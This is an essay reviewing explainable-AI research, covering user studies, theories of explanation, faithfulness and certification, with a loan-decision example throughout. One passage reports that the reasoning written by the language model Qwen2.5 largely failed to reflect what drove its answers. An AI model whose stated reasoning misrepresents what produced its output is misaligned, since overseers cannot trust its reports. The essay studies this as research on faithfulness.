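These results cast some doubt on the view that interpretable models are enough for high-stakes decisions. A loan officer who can see the lender's formula could correctly predict that a debt-free man with ten missed payments will get a loan, but not ask whether he should. The lender might help her more by flagging unusual records or asking for her own judgment first than by explaining the formula again.

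### Predicting complex algorithms

An experiment by Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) suggests that people can predict some very complex algorithms without an explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, they argue that people can do this if and only if the algorithm is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if people readily think of the concept it uses, compact if its behaviour amounts to one idea, and aligned if it applies that idea as they would. "Aligned" here does not mean that an AI system shares human values.

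In one study, 1,250 people were each assigned one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from a social media site. They studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

People correctly predicted an algorithm's output 85% of the time when it met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't. Accuracy was 79.6% for the hardest to predict of the five algorithms that met the conditions and 61.6% for the easiest of the other 20. One predictable algorithm had a large language model rate the quality of each post's writing. An unpredictable one counted words such as "I" and "my", a method people rarely thought of.

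Part of this result is close to true by definition, because people who have identified a concept can predict an algorithm that applies it as they would. The experiment is more informative about how often people identify the concept. Participants also described the algorithm in their own words, and two researchers scored each description from 0 for no real match to 3 for a complete match. Only 133 people gave descriptions that scored 2 or 3, and 125 of them had an algorithm that met all three conditions.

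This suggests that explanations could be useful for giving people concepts they wouldn't have thought of. Income, debt and missed payments are obvious factors for a lender to consider, but few people would guess that the formula multiplies two of them together. Telling them might make the formula's output much easier to predict. Popowski and colleagues didn't test this, since nobody in their experiment received an explanation.

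### Right predictions from a wrong idea

The descriptions also show that people can do well on prediction tests without describing the algorithm correctly. People whose description matched the algorithm completely were right 97.5% of the time, but 8% of all participants scored at least 80% with a description that matched poorly or not at all. One woman predicted that the shorter post in each pair would rank higher and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. For the algorithm that ranked posts by likes, someone who looked only at replies would have made the same predictions, because the posts in each pair were so far apart in the ranking that the two measures always agreed.

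This may not be a failure of understanding for someone who only wants to know what will appear in her feed. But she couldn't explain why if short posts stopped doing well, or if she cut words from her own posts to promote them and it didn't work.

Testers can reduce the problem by choosing cases where the right idea and the likely wrong ones give different answers, such as the brother's case, which tests the refused applicant's rule about missed payments. They need to know which wrong ideas are common, and can find out by first asking a few people to explain the model in their own words.

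### Testing whether people act on an explanation

An explanation can also fail because people don't do anything with it. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. The doctors imagined using it to choose a drug dose, and the teachers to place students in computer science courses. The researchers used the interviews to compile a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Some actions happen within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The catalogue also includes changes of mind.

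A designer can use the catalogue to state in advance what a piece of information should lead people to do, then check whether they do it. For example, the lender might claim that listing the dates of missed payments helps applicants correct errors. To test this, the lender could give volunteers a refusal letter and a bank statement showing that they made one of the "missed" payments on time. Half the letters would include the dates. It would count how many people in each group asked for a correction.

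The catalogue is a starting point for such tests, but it doesn't show that explanations work. The participants described what they would do with a mock-up, and people may behave differently on a busy ward. One doctor said that seeing the variables a model used would make her trust it more. If changes of mind count as actions, such an explanation would succeed even if it made her trust a bad model. A test of actionability therefore has to check whether people took the right action.

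### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) examined 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found that 36 reported a study with users. Many of these studies tested counterfactuals in general rather than a particular method of producing them. Of 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people, and only 7 compared it with another method in such a test.

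Without these tests, designers rely on intuition, and many assume that a good counterfactual changes as few features as possible. Keane and colleagues cite experiments by a group at the University of Ulm in which people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features much more highly than those that changed one. The refused applicant might therefore prefer "an income of 42 and a debt of 8" to "a debt of 7.5", although the second scores better on the usual distance measure. These results cast doubt on the designers' assumption, but the ratings don't measure which counterfactual she would learn more from.

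Sokol and Vogt propose that researchers test the parts of an explanation system separately, so that not every change requires a new user study. This is sensible for parts that are independent. But they also suggest that new counterfactual algorithms need only computational checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. The figures from Keane and colleagues and the small, mixed effects in later experiments with counterfactuals make that hard to accept.

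*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure for XAI as a whole. Of the 18,254 XAI papers found in a large database, only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

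The true share is probably higher, because the search omitted "user study", a very common name for this kind of research, and missed papers that mentioned participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five evaluated a method with users. That survey and the one by Keane and colleagues cover narrower samples, but both involved examining the papers directly, so a fifth to a quarter may be a better estimate for papers that propose new methods. On either estimate, most methods are published without evidence that they improve people's understanding.

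Cost only partly excuses researchers for not testing explanations on people. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 and estimated that testing one method on one task cost about $50. Some of the papers that Suh and colleagues rejected claimed that their models didn't need testing because they were explainable by design. The apartment experiments give good reason to doubt that claim.

### Who takes the tests and for how long

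Even when researchers test explanations on people, the tests are often poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many researchers asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others compared their explanation with an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors.

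Better studies often recruit people online, which makes large samples affordable. But unlike the applicant, an online participant paid a few dollars to predict loan decisions has no debt at stake, no brother asking for advice, and no reason to check the lender's records for errors. She also lacks the experience of a loan officer, who could be better at noticing strange decisions but also more likely to project his own judgments onto the model. Suh and colleagues raise a similar worry about students who stand in for pilots or doctors.

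Sokol and Vogt report that studies with real experts and real tasks can give very different results from simplified ones. They say explanations helped in some studies, had no effect in others and did harm in others, and they attribute much of this inconsistency to differences in context. If they are right, the lender can't learn from the apartment experiments how its own officers will respond to a formula. Sokol and Vogt also doubt that researchers can solve the problem by using language models to simulate users, because each real setting is too particular to imitate.

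Short sessions are another limitation. Participants spent five to eight minutes on the task in Colin and colleagues' study and about 20 minutes in Popowski and colleagues' study. Some students in Hase and Bansal's study struggled to remember what they had learned when they moved to the next phase of the test. A loan officer who uses a model every week might work out more about it than any of these participants did, or might stop reading the explanations after a month. The lender could test this by having its officers predict 20 of the model's decisions soon after training and another 20 three months later, including some for applicants unlike any in the explained cases they had seen.

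## Why theories of understanding are hard to turn into methods

Philosophers and psychologists mostly developed their theories of explanation for natural phenomena and human behavior. A programmer trying to build an explanation method on one of these theories soon runs into questions the theory doesn't cover. Some philosophers also doubt that theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks at all.

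### Whether theories of scientific explanation fit neural networks

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that four standard theories of explanation do apply to neural networks. Their argument relies on what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making an explanation more complicated doesn't stop it from being an explanation. If so, a huge network would be as explainable as a tiny one. On Carl Hempel's best-known account, for example, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. If she replaces one law with a thousand narrower ones that together imply it, she can still deduce the event, so she still has an explanation, even if nobody can follow it.

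Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, goes through the four theories and rejects each application.

| Theory | How Erasmus and colleagues apply it | Páez's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel's deductive account | Deduce the output from the input, all the network's weights, and the rule that it picks the most probable label | The weights are facts about one artefact, not laws |
| Hempel's statistical account | Use the training process and data to show that the outputs are probably accurate | This explains the network's accuracy, not a particular output |
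| Wesley Salmon's causal account | Trace the signals between artificial neurons | The network passes on numbers, not anything physical, so "signal" is only an analogy |
| The new mechanists' account | Describe the network's parts and what they do | A mechanism needs physical parts in space and time |

On the deductive account, the lender could explain the refusal by stating its formula, the applicant's income, debt and payment record, and the cut-off of 10. Páez replies more generally that the indefeasibility thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the thesis means that somebody can always give a true description of what produced it.

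He thinks nobody can do this for an opaque network, for two reasons. First, the inputs pass through so many nonlinear steps that people can't make sense of how the weights relate to the original features. Second, nobody can verify which weights the network is using, because many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well.

The second reason seems mistaken. The training data often don't determine the weights, but anyone who has the trained model's file can read the weights there. The applicant is asking about the network that scored her, and the lender has that network's file. The first reason is better, but a description can be true even if nobody can make sense of it. Erasmus and colleagues also say explicitly that their thesis isn't about how good an explanation is.

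Páez's argument about laws is stronger, though he isn't quite consistent. He compares a trained model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many possible inputs, but later writes that there is nothing general in the model. The lender's formula covers every possible applicant, but only at this lender, and Hempel didn't want laws to refer to particular things.

Páez may also be right that the two causal theories in the table don't fit, because both concern physical processes. Computer chips carry physical signals, but each run of a program can use different parts of the hardware, so tracing the signals would explain very little. Interventionism avoids this problem because it concerns only whether changing one thing changes another, which researchers can test inside a network by patching. Páez thinks a counterfactual theory like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice. Erasmus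 and colleagues did not use such theories because they considered them too dependent on context to fit their thesis.

Much of the dispute therefore concerns the word "explanation". A printout of a model's billion weights might count as an explanation on Hempel's account without helping any reader understand the model. Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" and would judge a method by whether people can use what they learn from it, for instance to fix a system or to game it. A designer can follow this advice without settling the dispute, but then has to decide who should understand the system and what they should understand about it.

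### What the theories leave for designers to decide

A program can't run until someone has chosen every setting, and these theories leave some settings open. Under Lipton's theory, the lender should cite a difference between the fact and the foil, but the theory doesn't specify which foil to use. Under Hilton and Slugoski's theory, the lender should mention abnormal conditions, but it's unclear who counts as normal. Designers can usually fill these gaps, but some take much more work than others.

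Asking the applicant for her foil is cheap, since it takes one more question on the form and one more run of the model. The greater cost may be disclosure. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* lists revealing personal or proprietary information among the ways an explanation can go wrong. Suppose the lender's website tells people what income they would need with any debt and payment record they enter. A competitor guesses that the answer has the form p + qD + rM + tDM, where D is debt and M is missed payments, and asks four questions:

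| Debt | Missed payments | Income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 |

The first row gives p = 10, the second q = 2, the third r = 0 and the fourth t = 1. The competitor now has the lender's complete rule, 10 + 2D + DM.

The lender can find out what is normal by counting past applicants, but somebody has to choose which applicants to count. Suppose half of all applicants owe at least 10, while a fifth have missed at least two payments. The refused applicant's payment record is then more unusual than her debt. But if she is 24, and only one in twenty applicants under 25 owes that much, her debt may be the more unusual of the two for her age. The reason she is given would depend on the comparison group, even though the model's calculation is the same. People also treat breaking a rule as abnormal, and the lender can't find out what the rules are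 by counting applicants.

Finding out what the reader already knows probably takes the most work. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* used ten interviews to identify common patterns of reasoning about a single task, but these patterns don't show what any particular reader believes. A lender would need to interview applicants and loan officers separately, and might have to repeat the interviews as people's ideas about AI changed. Explanations that use human concepts can also require a set of examples for each concept. According to Longo and colleagues, the examples can be costly to collect, and the concepts people choose may be incomplete or inaccurate.

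Advice about what to change also requires knowledge of causes. Páez argues that a genuine counterfactual requires knowing the space of possibilities: what could change, what couldn't, and what else would change with it. Researchers who want to add such causal knowledge to counterfactual methods admit that they rarely have it. In the applicant's case, the lender would have to know that taking a second job would mean borrowing money for a car. The lender could hardly find that out for every applicant, but she already knows it and could enter it herself if the form let her change several things at once.

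The best reply to these difficulties is that an explanation's purpose settles many of the choices. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König give the example of a counterfactual explanation that a loan applicant would have been approved if she were younger. This doesn't help her get a loan, because she can't become younger, but it may be what she needs to challenge the decision as discriminatory. The purpose also determines how to test a method, so a method for finding faults, for example, has to help developers find them.

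This helps a good deal, but an applicant who only wants to get approved still has several true counterfactuals to choose from, and she and the lender may not share a purpose. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan. The lender deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. A theory of how to select explanations can't prevent this if the lender is free to choose the purpose.

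### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Designers who follow theories of how people judge explanations can end up with explanations that are less faithful to the model. Freiesleben and König complain that researchers often promote a method by showing that it highlights the parts of an image a person would look at. Readers then feel that they can trust the model, though the method may have been fitted to human intuition. Freiesleben and König consider this a category mistake, because XAI should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, not persuade them to trust it.

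Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. "People who miss payments are less likely to repay" may justify refusing someone a loan, but it doesn't explain why the lender approved the applicant's brother, who had also missed payments. People often justify their own decisions without knowing the actual reasons. Freiesleben and König don't think this excuses XAI from giving explanations that are faithful to the process that produced the decision.

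*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* makes the opposite complaint, that researchers have put explanations' fidelity to the model ahead of whether people can understand them. Its example is highlighting the words that most influenced a program for detecting fake reviews. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to shoppers. Shoppers may reasonably ignore the words, even if they correctly show what influenced the program.

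The evidence that people leave faithful explanations unused is weak. The fake-review survey collected only ratings, and it didn't cleanly compare faithful explanations with convincing ones, because highlighted words may not show the real basis of a decision.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the conflict as a paradox. They argue that deep explanations are faithful but too complex for most users, while simple ones are understandable but incomplete or false. They conclude that XAI can't provide explanations that are both truthful and useful.

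This goes too far, because an incomplete explanation doesn't have to be false. "You would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment" leaves out almost everything about the lender's model, but it is true, short and useful. Freiesleben and König similarly say that each method describes some aspects of a model and neglects others. Part of the paradox comes from how Afroogh and colleagues define their terms. If a second model is completely faithful to the first, they no longer count the first as a black box, so it doesn't need XAI. On that definition, XAI can't produce a completely faithful explanation, however good its methods become.

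The conflict remains when a model is so complicated that every short statement about it has important exceptions. A lender could then be tempted to omit them because applicants prefer a simple letter.

### Different meanings and separate literatures

Researchers in different fields use the same words for different things. Longo and colleagues list seven terms that cause confusion, including explainability, interpretability, transparency and understanding. Some researchers treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms, while others distinguish them sharply. Sources also disagree about whether trustworthiness is the main goal of XAI or XAI is a part of trustworthiness.

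Such differences can affect what people think they have learned. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* contrasts the question "why did the system deny me credit" with the question of why someone isn't creditworthy. A computer scientist who promises to explain a credit decision usually means to answer the first, but an economist might expect an answer to the second. The word "counterfactual" causes similar confusion. Many counterfactual methods ignore how the inputs affect one another, so Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues suggest calling the results contrastive. But "contrastive" has a different meaning in Lipton's work, where a contrastive explanation compares a fact with a foil.

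In 2017, Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg described XAI as "the inmates running the asylum". They meant that researchers were building explanations for people like themselves instead of drawing on what philosophers and psychologists already knew. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* still applied the phrase to the field in 2025.

A later count suggests that the concern remained justified for some years, though it covered what systems offered people, not which literature researchers cited. Afroogh and colleagues report that Hoffman started with 165 articles and found 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 that met strict criteria, including actually generating explanations. He sorted what the systems offered into seven categories, from basic features of the input to explanations that adapt as the user interacts with them. The adaptive kind helped people most in making sense of a system, but researchers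 used it least, as one would expect if they had paid little attention to the idea that explaining is a conversation.

Longo and colleagues say one reason for the lack of contact is that researchers can barely keep up with publications in their own field. Freiesleben and König add that not every paper has to involve every discipline. In their view, philosophers and mathematicians can work out what counts as an explanation without running a study, but researchers have to test explanations with people to find out which are good for a particular audience. The danger is that the two groups never compare their results.

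### Joining conceptual work to experiments

Experts from philosophy, psychology, computer science and human-computer interaction contributed to Longo and colleagues' manifesto, which sets out 27 open problems. It proposes combining conceptual work with experiments to find a useful account of understanding. Philosophers would clarify what understanding is and revise their accounts as psychologists learn more about how people interact with AI. Researchers developing methods would draw on existing theories of how people ask questions and judge answers.

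They also want to standardize the field's vocabulary. Researchers would first collect and compare how people use each term, then agree on criteria for a good definition, and ideally define the terms once and for all. A shared platform would sort research from different disciplines and maintain a glossary. At a minimum, all authors would say what they mean by their terms.

This plan directly addresses the separation between disciplines. Its minimum goal would take almost no effort and prevent many misunderstandings. The more ambitious goal is doubtful. Even Páez, who contributed to the manifesto, argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that no amount of conceptual analysis will produce a clear definition of "explanation" in AI. The manifesto also does not resolve the philosophical disagreements. It calls the conceptual map of explanation and understanding quite clear, but reports no consensus on whether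 false information can help people understand an AI system.

The plan also doesn't specify which foil a designer should use or whom to count as normal. Experiments could show which choice helps most people, but somebody would have to run them for each kind of decision. Longo and colleagues suggest supplementing small studies with virtual participants, which would save money. But this could weaken the experimental half of the plan, because a simulated applicant may not misunderstand a letter the way real applicants do.

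### Deriving interpretable models from symmetries

A more formal approach starts from a definition of interpretability and works out what a model must be like to satisfy it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions don't tell researchers how to test or design for interpretability. A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same. Swapping 3 for −3, for example, leaves its absolute value the same. They propose four conditions of this general kind:

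1. The user can predict the model's outputs. A loan officer might translate an applicant's record into her own terms, such as "large debt, two missed payments", and predict a refusal. Or the model might calculate its score first, and she might translate that into "refused". The two routes should lead to the same answer for every applicant.
2. The model keeps only the information that matters for the task.
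3. The model and the user mean the same things by their concepts.
4. The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about. If the officer can only add and subtract, the lender's formula fails this condition because it multiplies.

The first condition is close to simulatability, and Barbiero and colleagues conclude that it is essential but not enough. It is also impossible to check directly for most models because there are too many possible inputs. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The second condition makes checking more practical. For example, an application form with 50 yes-or-no questions allows more than a quadrillion combinations of answers, but if three of the questions contain everything relevant, an auditor needs to check only eight combinations.

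*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar set of conditions into measurements and design rules. It assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason, and derives constraints that researchers can either encourage during training or build into a model's structure. Building a constraint into the structure guarantees that it holds for every input, while training usually satisfies it only approximately and for inputs like those in the training data.

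One constraint is that if a change makes a concept apply more strongly for the user, it must do the same for the model. Barbiero and colleagues tested this on three models that handle images and text, using copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red. All three models' rankings by redness differed substantially from the correct order, and two models sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. Given reference images sorted by redness, one of the models ranked the test images perfectly without further training.

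Another constraint is that the output must depend on the concepts or words offered as an explanation. The researchers scored violations of this constraint from 0 to 1. The reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 wrote alongside its answers scored above 0.8, so the model's predictions depended largely on information that wasn't in that reasoning. This is a useful test of faithfulness because it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the reasoning convincing.

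Barbiero and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. To test this, they trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was more than ten times as high for a model that relied on the concepts alone as for an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a component that carries information the concepts miss, closed most of the gap.

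The residual weakens this claim because the full model can be accurate even when its readable part doesn't explain the decision. Suppose the lender used its linear surrogate as the readable part and a residual supplied the rest. The surrogate wrongly refused the applicant with a debt of 20 and a clean record. The residual would add the missing 20 points and the lender would approve her, but someone who read only the concepts would still expect a refusal.

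Even so, this approach replaces vague terms with conditions that researchers can check, and it can build faithfulness into a model. Researchers can use it without settling whether Hempel's theories apply to networks. But the earlier paper assumes that the properties of the user's mental model are already known, so the designer still has to find out, for example, which concepts loan officers use and how many they can keep in mind. The longer paper's research questions concern how models behave, so its experiments don't show whether people understand the resulting models better.

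### Proposals to limit or replace XAI

Other researchers think the field should promise less. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that bad explanations can lead to wrong decisions, manipulation and violations of privacy, though it doesn't call for abandoning explanations altogether. It gives a useful list of faults to look for, such as reasons the model didn't use and evidence selected to hide a problem. It doesn't offer a general standard for a good explanation, because it holds that what makes one good depends on the goal, the person and the context. Designers therefore have as many choices to make as before, but a better idea of how those choices can go wrong.

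Afroogh and colleagues would replace much of XAI. By XAI they mean post-hoc explanations intended mainly to give users appropriate trust, so their criticism doesn't apply to models like the lender's formula that people can read directly. Their alternative has four parts:

- Experts in a field test and certify an AI system's outputs.
- Researchers give AI more rigorous scientific foundations.
- Designers adapt systems to particular groups of users.
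- Specialists analyse models without claiming to explain the world.

They compare the first part to medicine. Doctors have prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed it is effective. The comparison has some experimental support, since explanations don't reliably help people catch a system's mistakes. In one study they cite, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognize the bias.

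For users who only need to know whether they can rely on a system, certification removes the conflict between convincing and faithful explanations. It also makes philosophers' definitions of "explanation" less important. But to adapt systems to their users, someone still has to find out what those users know and need. Like Krishnan's proposal to pursue practical aims directly, certification works best where experts can check whether the outputs are right.

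Tests of a lending model often can't check its refusals, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A well-tested model can also refuse someone because of a clerical error. The applicant can't tell from a certificate that the model was tested whether the lender has recorded an on-time payment as missed, or whether correcting the record would get her the loan.
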